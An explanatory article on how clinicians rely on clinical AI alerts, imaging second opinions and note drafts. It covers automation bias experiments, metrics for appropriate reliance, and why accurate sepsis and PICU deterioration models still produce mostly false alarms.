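# Alerts, explanations and hand-offs in clinical AI, and how clinicians rely on them under time pressure

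## Clinical AI at the bedside and what appropriate reliance means

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians warnings, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer systems use artificial intelligence. Some are models trained on the records or images of past patients, and others are large language models (LLMs), which process and generate text and are also used in chatbots. Few of these systems act on a patient directly. A clinician usually looks at the output and decides what to do, so the effect on the patient depends partly on how often the system is right and partly on how the clinician interprets and uses its output.

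### The forms in which AI reaches a clinician

A risk alert comes from a model that runs in the background of the electronic health record. For example, the model might recalculate each ward patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) throughout the day and put a warning on the nurse's screen when that chance passes a set threshold.

In imaging, AI usually supplies a second opinion. Software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, for example, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading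 to do.

An LLM can also check a clinician's treatment plan. For example, when she writes up a visit and the treatment she intends, the LLM can flag that the chosen antibiotic conflicts with an allergy recorded two years earlier.

When AI drafts a note, the clinician edits it instead of writing it. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot uses a smartphone to record the conversation with the patient, then puts a draft note into the health record. Stanford Health Care has produced more than a million notes with the tool, according to *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* in Becker's Hospital Review.

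Sometimes an AI assesses patients before a specialist does. In autonomous eye screening, software analyses photographs of the retinas of people with diabetes and refers only those with a positive result to an eye specialist. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, one such system detected 87.2% of those who had the disease and gave a correct negative result to 90.7% of those who did not. At that rate, about one in eight people with the disease would get a negative result, and no specialist would look at their images that day.

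The work of catching an AI error varies greatly with the type of output. A radiologist can check the software's reading against the same X-ray. A doctor reviewing a drafted note has to remember what the patient said, because the draft doesn't show that a symptom was left out. A nurse may have no way to retrace a sepsis score, and can then only examine the patient.

Regulators and health economists sort these systems mainly by how much they do alone. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a proposal for how health systems should pay for such tools, uses a scale from 1, for software that highlights an abnormal area, to 5, for the autonomous retinal reader. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, suggested a similar scale for generative AI in August 2026. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, explains that the FDA added a second axis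 for how bad the consequences are if somebody relies on a wrong output.

### How far clinical AI is in use

The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI-based medical devices by September 2026, with radiology accounting for the largest share, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). This count doesn't measure use, and the surveys that do are often a year or two out of date. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for health technology, found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their health records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Generative AI was less common in 2024, when 31.5% of hospitals had it in their records, according to a survey of 2,174 hospitals summarised by the urgent-care journal JUCM. Note-drafting tools have spread quickly since then. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic,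 a widely used record system, had adopted them, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. It found that 72% used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice had. Most AI use was for reading and paperwork, such as summarising research and standards of care (39%) or charts (28%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

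Clinicians also consult AI on their own initiative. OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, mostly treatment. The study also found that doctors often asked about fields outside their own specialty. This is a natural use for such a tool, but errors are hardest to spot there, since a cardiologist asking about a rash is less likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong answer.

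### The clinician as the safeguard

Hospitals deploy most of this software assuming that a clinician will catch its errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" and warns that people do not always review AI output well or consistently.

According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. The article also warns that once a tool becomes part of the standard of care, a physician who ignores it may face a negligence claim.

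In the United States, whether the FDA oversees decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), one condition for falling outside the legal definition of a device is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. For exempt products, the clinician's review partly replaces the FDA's. The FDA does not extend this exemption to software for urgent decisions, because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time for the review.

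A clinician who uses a good model won't necessarily get a good result. Sánchez covers one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its score matters less than the 16-point gap between it and the physicians with access to it. The scores don't show what caused the gap. The physicians may have rejected correct answers, or may have asked questions that didn't elicit them.

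### Four outcomes

Each piece of AI advice is either right or wrong, and the clinician either follows it or does not. A sepsis alert can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance: the patient has sepsis and gets treatment early | Under-reliance: the patient has sepsis and treatment comes late |
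| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: a patient without sepsis gets antibiotics for nothing | Appropriate reliance: the nurse examines the patient and dismisses the alert |

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

Trusting an AI to the right degree is not enough for appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A clinician who always follows it makes 90 appropriate decisions and over-relies on it in the other 10. A second clinician matches her trust to the AI's accuracy by following it 90% of the time, but she can't tell which advice is wrong. On average, she follows 81 correct recommendations and rejects one incorrect one, so she makes only 82 appropriate decisions. To beat 90, she needs some way to tell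 bad advice from good, whether from the patient, the medical record or the AI's own output.

The table also simplifies practice. The two errors are seldom equally harmful. An unneeded course of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated sepsis, so a sensible nurse will tolerate some over-reliance. Outside yes-or-no decisions, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. And nobody at the bedside knows which row of the table applies, so a careful clinician who follows well-supported advice that turns out to be mistaken is still counted as over-relying. Sánchez avoids this problem by looking at how the clinician reasons. In "calibrated" reliance, the clinician forms her own hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In "uncalibrated" reliance, she starts from the output and defers to it when she disagrees.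 Sánchez presents these as ends of a scale, but no study has yet placed real clinicians on it. Most experiments score outcomes instead, using formulas that also have to separate reliance from mere agreement.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a woman back because the software marked harmless tissue. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, such as a tumour in an unmarked part of the image. Omission errors are easy to overlook because an unmarked image does not seem like advice, even though it amounts to advice that nothing is there.

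The idea comes from aviation, where computers had taken over much of the flying and monitoring. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students worked on a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

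Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid worked, aided students got about 83 right and unaided students got 72. On the 12 where it failed, the totals imply that aided students got fewer than six right, while unaided students got almost all of them. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on roughly one event in five.

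The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid does not explain these results. Surveys in which clinicians sound wary of AI should therefore offer limited reassurance, because people can doubt a tool in general and still go along with it in a particular case. The scientific publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, and Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% used AI at work while only 37% called AI tools trustworthy.

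Students at a simulator differ from nurses on a ward, but researchers have also documented both errors in professional pilots, including pilots in two-person crews. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that experts and novices alike monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. AHRQ adds that when a model rarely errs, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few errors it does make.

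### Human-centred design

Skitka's group also asked why people follow a wrong instruction. People may never look at the other information, or they may look and give it too little weight. Displaying the patient's blood pressure beside a sepsis alert helps a nurse who would not have looked it up, but does little for one who has seen it and trusts the alert more. Designers cannot tell which problem they have without studying how clinicians use the system.

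Human-centred design starts with studying how clinicians work. Before designing a sepsis alert, the team spends time on the ward to learn who would receive it, what that person is usually doing at that moment, what they would check before acting and whether they are allowed to order the recommended test. Nurses and doctors then help design the alert, and they may point out early on that it should go to somebody else. Next, the team tests a prototype on realistic cases with clinicians who did not help make it. To reveal over-reliance, some cases must include wrong advice and some must include a sick patient whom the system fails to flag. The team revises the design, tests it again and continues to monitor it after launch, because the patients, the staff and the model may all change.

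Doctors seem willing to take part in decisions about AI in their practice. In the AMA's survey, 55% wanted to be consulted about these decisions, and a further 30% wanted responsibility for them.

The FDA asks for less. To show that clinicians can review a recommendation for themselves, its non-binding guidance advises developers to describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, development and validation results, with the most decision-relevant information first. This information makes it possible for clinicians to check a recommendation, but does not establish that they do. The students in Skitka's study knew that the aid was fallible and had accurate gauges in front of them, yet most still followed most of its wrong instructions. Only a trial with users would expose this problem, and the FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

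## How reliance is measured and what clinicians do when AI is wrong

A nurse who correctly starts antibiotics after a sepsis alert may have decided to treat before the alert appeared, so her decision alone doesn't show appropriate reliance. To know whether the AI changed anything, researchers need her judgement from before the advice as well as her decision after it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked people to decide, showed them the AI's advice and then let them decide again. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices instead of people who do the task for a living, so this section relies mostly on the few experiments with clinicians.

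### Ten invented patients

Dr Adams, an invented doctor, sees ten patients who may have sepsis. For each one she writes down the chance of sepsis as a percentage (I, her initial estimate), looks at the AI's estimate (A, the advice) and writes down a final estimate (F). She treats anyone at 50% or above, and the AI recommends treatment at the same level.

| Patient | Sepsis? | I | A | F | First decision / AI / final decision | Weight of advice |
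|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 70 | 90 | 80 | right / right / right | 0.5 |
| 2 | no | 20 | 10 | 20 | right / right / right | 0 |
| 3 | no | 40 | 20 | 30 | right / right / right | 0.5 |
| 4 | yes | 60 | 80 | 80 | right / right / right | 1 |
| 5 | yes | 30 | 80 | 60 | wrong / right / right | 0.6 |
| 6 | yes | 40 | 90 | 40 | wrong / right / wrong | 0 |
| 7 | no | 60 | 20 | 70 | wrong / right / wrong | −0.25 |
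| 8 | yes | 80 | 30 | 40 | right / wrong / wrong | 0.8 |
| 9 | no | 20 | 70 | 20 | right / wrong / right | 0 |
| 10 | yes | 30 | 30 | 30 | wrong / wrong / wrong | undefined |

The weight of advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the doctor's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the doctor's final estimate. It measures how far the doctor moves towards the AI's estimate, as a share of the initial gap. For patient 1, Dr Adams moved 10 of the 20 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. For patient 7, she moved away from the AI's estimate, so the weight is negative. For patient 10, her initial estimate matched the AI's, so the formula divides by zero. Her average over the other nine patients is 0.35. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts people's usual weight of advice at about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners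 judging cancer risk with an AI that put it at 0.54.

Weights below 0 or above 1 can distort an average, so some researchers use a normalised form, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which always lies between 0 and 1. However, this form does not show the direction of the movement. Patient 7 now gets 0.17, as if Dr Adams had moved a little towards the AI, although she moved away from it. Her average rises to 0.40.

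Neither version measures whether the advice was right. Dr Adams's second-largest shift was for patient 8, where she dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one, which is called a negative consultation. Patient 5 was a positive consultation, in which correct advice led her to fix an error. She had one of each in ten cases, so both rates are 10%, and she made six correct decisions both before and after seeing the advice. Rosbach and colleagues found a negative consultation rate of 7% among pathologists, and rates in earlier medical studies ranged from 6% to 11%.

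A low rate of negative consultations may only mean that the AI was seldom wrong. Dr Adams could have had at most two, with patients 8 and 9, because only there did wrong advice meet a correct first judgement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divide by the number of opportunities and report two rates:

- Correct following (their "relative AI reliance") is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person ends up right. Dr Adams managed this with one patient out of three (5, but not 6 or 7), or 33%.
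- Correct rejection ("relative self-reliance") is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person stays right. Dr Adams managed one out of two (9, but not 8), or 50%.

Patients 1 to 4 and patient 10 are excluded because the AI only confirmed what Dr Adams already thought. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use a simpler count, which would treat patient 10 as a case of over-reliance even though Dr Adams would have made the same mistake without AI.

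The rates of correct following and correct rejection have to be read together. A doctor who switched to the AI's answer at random half the time it contradicted her would score about 50% on both. If she switched 30% of the time, she would score about 30% on correct following and 70% on correct rejection. The two rates add up to about 100% however often she switches at random, so only a total above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad.

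Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. In the group that saw plain advice, participants whom the AI contradicted switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right (correct following) and kept their own 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (correct rejection). They therefore gave way to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers nevertheless took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

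### Agreement and override rates

Hospitals log how often clinicians follow the software and how often they override it, but they rarely record what a clinician thought before an alert. To see what such a log leaves out, suppose two more doctors see the same ten patients as Dr Adams and make the same first decisions. All three switch to the AI's answer in two of the five cases where it contradicts them, but not in the same two. Dr Brown switches on patients 5 and 6, and Dr Clark on patients 8 and 9.

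| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown | Dr Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Override rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive consultations | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative consultations | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct following | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Correct rejection | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Correct final decisions | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An administrator who saw only the log could not tell these doctors apart, although Dr Brown makes twice as many correct decisions as Dr Clark. The doctor and the AI also agreed from the start in half of the cases, so most of the 70% does not reflect reliance.

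*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data pooled from four medical experiments, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's in 79% of cases, but they had changed their minds after seeing its output in only 8%.

### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied over-reliance on AI in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for every image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which presumably helped to build trust, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

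| Radiologists | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was correct, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the grades right when it was wrong. When the AI suggested too high a grade, inexperienced radiologists also shifted their grades further towards it than the others did.

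The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the radiologists saw the suggestion while they graded. Without a first judgement to compare with, nobody can say how many of the 12 images they would have graded correctly alone. Sánchez's review treats the results of simulated reading experiments as worth following up, but not as a measure of how much harm reliance does in practice.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a British experiment, has since filled part of the gap. Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. This time the product itself made the errors. On 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed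 their gaze on these images slightly less often.

On 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women with the AI, compared with 21% when reading alone. This is odd, but perhaps a mark prompts a second look at one spot, which an experienced reader can see is harmless, while an unmarked image gives her nothing specific to check. So the damage in this experiment came from errors of omission, and lowering the software's threshold to avoid these errors would increase reading time. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds, compared with 25 for those with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

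### Clinicians who ignored right advice

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined simulations in six diagnostic settings with more than 300 professionals: 12 radiologists reading knee scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures, 21 clinicians interpreting heart tracings, and 274 endoscopy professionals across three sets of videos. In each setting, the clinician recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. The AI's accuracy was about 80% in the settings where the paper reports it.

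When the AI contradicted them, these clinicians changed their answer 28% of the time. The paper's odds ratios imply that they correctly rejected more than 80% of wrong suggestions when their own diagnosis was right, and correctly followed about a third of right suggestions when it was wrong. These two rates add up to more than 100%, so the clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they missed most of the available benefit. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the paper's results (its abstract gives 2).

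Cabitza and colleagues also scored appropriate reliance at 28%, which they class as "poor". This figure needs careful interpretation because it depends partly on changes in clinicians' confidence. The score counts cases in which clinicians correct their mistakes, resist wrong advice or, rarely, find the right answer after both they and the AI were wrong. When clinician and AI agree from the start, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. A doctor who was right, saw correct advice and stayed equally confident gets no credit. Dr Adams would score anywhere from 20% to 70% depending on her confidence alone, and an expert who was already certain and always right could score zero.

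The appropriate reliance score is also unstable. Campagner and colleagues, whose data overlap with these, report 51% overall. For what appears to be the same experiment, in which 21 clinicians in Siena read 20 heart tracings, they report 52% and Cabitza and colleagues report 17%. Both papers describe the same formula, so the difference presumably comes from how each team treated the confidence ratings or which answer it took as final. Counts of how often clinicians changed their answers are safer evidence.

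Those counts support the claim of under-reliance, most clearly for the knee scans, where radiologists rejected correct advice about seven times as often as they accepted it. They had little reason to defer to the AI, which was right 80% of the time, while they were right 79% of the time alone. But radiologists and an equally accurate AI can still catch each other's mistakes if they err on different scans, and most of these radiologists did not use the advice this way. The exception was those who had felt unsure and saw plain advice, and every change of mind in that group was for the better.

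### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from how errors are counted. When an AI is right four times out of five, clinicians have four times as many chances to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice, so under-reliance will usually be the more common error even among clinicians who are equally prone to both.

A Swedish experiment shows this in its raw counts. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary-care doctors and medical students, first alone and then with an invented AI that was wrong on three of them. Participants stuck to a wrong diagnosis despite right advice 746 times and gave up a right diagnosis after wrong advice 174 times. By that count, under-reliance was over four times as common. As rates, the two faults look about equal: participants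 failed to follow right advice in 49% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 54% of the cases where it could have hurt. (The first rate is the shakier one. The paper's counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, while its text reports 75%, so participants may have followed right advice more often than this.)

Participants in Hedman's experiment were therefore poor at telling right advice from wrong, but they did better with the AI than without it because it was right on 18 of the 21 photographs. The photographs it got wrong were also harder. Without the AI, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the rest. People rely on advice more when they are unsure, which makes wrong advice on hard cases dangerous.

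Counting can't explain everything, because the rates differ too. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about half of the vulnerable cases in Sweden and in fewer than a fifth in Cabitza's simulations. The order of events may matter. Cabitza's clinicians committed to a diagnosis moments before seeing the AI's, so changing course meant admitting a mistake. Hedman's participants assessed all the photographs alone before seeing them again in a new order with the AI's answer alongside. Taib's readers had six weeks between their unaided and aided readings, and Dratsch's never gave an unaided answer. In these three experiments, people formed a judgement with the advice already in view, and over-reliance was heavy in all three. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and only a trial that assigns the order at random can isolate its effect.

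The task probably also affects how often clinicians defer to AI. Whether a knee is injured is a yes-or-no question, on which a specialist may hold a firm view. BI-RADS has several grades, and a radiologist hesitating between two neighbouring ones can easily adopt the AI's suggestion. The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians defer most when the AI is clearly better than they are. On heart tracings, clinicians alone were right 56% of the time and the AI 70%, and automation bias was higher than in the other settings Campagner and colleagues studied. But specialists reading spinal X-rays deferred in 44% of disagreements, more than any other group, to an AI that was less accurate than they were. With seven specialists and 12 images, that may be chance.

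Dratsch's results suggest that experience protects against wrong advice, but without unaided readings, the experienced radiologists may simply have been better at grading. Hedman and colleagues' data can separate these two explanations. On the three photographs with wrong advice, medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and that of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. The experienced doctors finished higher mainly because they started higher. They lost slightly more percentage points than the students but a smaller share of their initial accuracy, about a third compared with about half, so experience gave some protection, though less than Dratsch's table suggests. Experience may also make people harder to help. Novices reading heart tracings with plain AI advice changed their minds in about a quarter of cases, always to agree with the AI, while experts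 did so in fewer than one in ten.

### Planted errors and rare errors

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too scarce to study. If an AI is wrong on one case in 50, a radiologist who reads 60 cases will see about one error, which is too few to show how she usually responds. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. The AI was wrong on 47% of cases in Taib's test set and on half in Schemmer's, although Schemmer's software was 86% accurate on reviews in general.

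Such tests can show whether clinicians recognise a wrong output and which types of error they miss. They also allow a fair comparison between two versions of a screen, since both are tested with the same errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes another test, in Milan, where radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

Laboratory studies don't establish the rate of harm in a working clinic. They may underestimate how often clinicians overlook what the AI overlooked, because AI errors and disease are both rarer in practice. A reader who notices that the AI is wrong every few cases will start to distrust it, so she will perform better in the test than she would with a product that has been right for months. Cancer was present in 40 of Taib's 60 cases, whereas the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic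 Imaging (2025), puts the figure in North American screening at about 0.4%. He points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer.

Other differences have the opposite effect. In a clinic, clinicians can check earlier images and ask colleagues or the patient, and mistakes have consequences. AuntMinnie reports that the British experiment's researchers urged caution about its results and proposed using them to design further studies. Each of these experiments also kept the AI's error rate fixed within a given task, so none can show how reliance changes as errors become rarer.

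Even if the laboratory rates did carry over, their effect would depend on how often the AI errs. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment. Readers would then miss about three more cancers in every 100. If the AI helped them find four more among the other 90, they would still find more cancers than without it. An AI can therefore raise detection overall, as AI support did in the MASAI screening trial, even if it badly misleads readers on the cancers it misses.

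### What usability testing covers

Manufacturers of medical devices already have to study how people use their products. The international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1, follows much the same cycle as human-centred design, but manufacturers must also identify the situations in which a mistake could cause harm, and finish with an evaluation in which representative users work through them. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors takes the same approach. It concentrates on "critical tasks", those that could seriously harm someone if a user did them wrong or left them out, and recommends at least 15 participants from each user group in the final test.

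Both documents are mainly about use error, as when a nurse overlooks a warning because the text is too small or enters a dose in the wrong field. Following a wrong sepsis score doesn't fit this idea well, because the nurse read the screen correctly and did what it recommended, and the error was in the algorithm's output. Manufacturers test the algorithm's accuracy in separate studies. A product can therefore pass a usability test in which every output was correct and an accuracy study in which no clinician took part, without anyone observing how clinicians respond to a wrong output.

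Neither document rules out such a test. If a manufacturer's risk analysis lists "clinician accepts a false negative" as a hazardous situation, the final evaluation ought to test for it. Fifteen participants are enough to reveal a common problem but too few to rule out a fairly frequent one. If each participant saw one wrong output and none followed it, clinicians could still follow wrong outputs up to 18% of the time (at 95% confidence).

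Cabitza and colleagues want regulators to make well-calibrated reliance a criterion for approving and certifying AI that gives second opinions. A score reported as 17% in one paper and 52% in another, for what looks like the same experiment, is not ready for that use. Correct following and correct rejection would be easier to write into a rule, since measuring them requires only a first decision, the advice, a final decision and the right answer.

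## Why accurate models still produce many false alarms

In the reliance experiments, the AI was right in at least half the cases, but most alerts for a rare condition are false even when the model is accurate. A nurse who dismisses most sepsis alerts may therefore be relying on the system appropriately.

### Positive predictive value

The share of alerts that are true depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Sensitivity here is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition.

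Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 20 patients with sepsis, it flags 16. Of the 980 without sepsis, it flags 10%, or 98. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 14%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so specificity affects the PPV more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity to 97% would cut the false alarms from 98 to about 29 and raise the PPV to 35%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would raise the PPV only to 17%. If 10% of patients had sepsis, the original model would have a PPV of 47%.

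An alert with a PPV of 14% is still informative, because it means the patient's chance of sepsis has risen from 2% to 14%. But at this prevalence, a model with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above 98.4% for most of its alerts to be true.

Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't show how many alerts are false. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common the condition is, a model with an AUROC above 0.9 can still be wrong in most of its alerts when the condition is rare.

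### Moving the threshold

Hospitals can usually choose the score at which a model raises an alert. A higher threshold improves specificity but makes the model miss more cases. The table shows three thresholds for the same invented model, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis. The model's AUROC is 0.93.

| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | PPV |
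|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 310 | 6% |
| Middle | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 12 | 29 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more cases but adds 69 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low catches three more but adds about 71 false alarms for each. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary check. If a missed case is 19 times as bad, an alert is worthwhile whenever the patient's risk exceeds one in 20.

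*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between catching more emergencies and raising fewer alerts for P-WIN, a model for the children's intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN predicts four emergencies: resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline and an unplanned breathing tube. The researchers replayed the records of 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022 to see when the model would have raised alerts. To warn of 38% of emergencies, it would have raised 0.03 alerts per patient-day, or about three a day in a unit with 100 patients. Warning of 66% would have required ten alerts a day in the same unit, and warning of 80% would have required 20.

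The hospital's existing rule-based tool needed ten alerts a day to warn of 38% of cases. A better model can therefore reduce false alarms without missing more cases, which changing the threshold alone can't do.

### Counting patients and counting alerts

From January to April 2026, the Philadelphia team ran P-WIN in shadow mode, scoring live patients without showing alerts to staff. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 1,005 patients every 30 minutes and flagged 73% of 99 emergencies one to 24 hours ahead. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that were correct, was 12% or 4%, depending on the unit of counting.

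The 12% is a share of admissions. About 300 of the 1,132 admissions had at least one alert, and in 36 of these an alert came within the 24 hours before the child's first emergency. The 4% is a share of individual alerts. Suppose a child is above the threshold for three days before a cardiac arrest and triggers an alert every 12 hours. The admission counts as a success, but only the last two of the six alerts do, because the other four came too early. Some children in the study followed roughly this pattern. The 4% is therefore a somewhat harsh measure, since the earlier alerts count as false even though the child was already in danger.

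Mehta's team got a far more favorable figure when they first tested the model's accuracy. In that test, they used one randomly chosen moment from each admission without an emergency instead of the whole admission.

| Data | Unit of counting | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 records | Sampled moments, two hours ahead | about 60% |
| 2021–2022 records | Admissions with alerts | 11% |
| 2026, shadow mode | Admissions with alerts | 12% |
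| 2026, shadow mode | Single alerts | 4% |

These figures are all correct, but only the last describes what a nurse would face each time an alert appeared, and it doesn't measure how often alerts would appear. P-WIN produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, so a nurse with two patients would see one every two or three days, while a doctor covering 24 beds would see about five a day. Tweedy and colleagues accept that a PPV of 4% may be too low for alerts that interrupt work, and suggest reserving active notifications for the children at highest risk.

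They also conclude that P-WIN can detect more emergencies "without increasing alert fatigue", the gradual loss of response in clinicians who see too many alerts. Their evidence is that, at the same alert rate, P-WIN detected 61% of emergencies and the older tool detected 39%. But the trial ran in shadow mode, so nobody saw the alerts and it couldn't measure fatigue. Shadow mode does help in counting false alarms, because in live use staff who respond to a true alert may prevent the emergency, which makes the alert look false.

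### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) misreported this figure as the percentage of patients the model classified correctly. At the threshold tested, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. Out of 1,000 hospitalised patients, the model would have flagged about 190, of whom 23 had sepsis, and missed another 47 who had it.

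Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. However, the model was already missing two-thirds of cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called Epic's definition, based on billing codes, imprecise.

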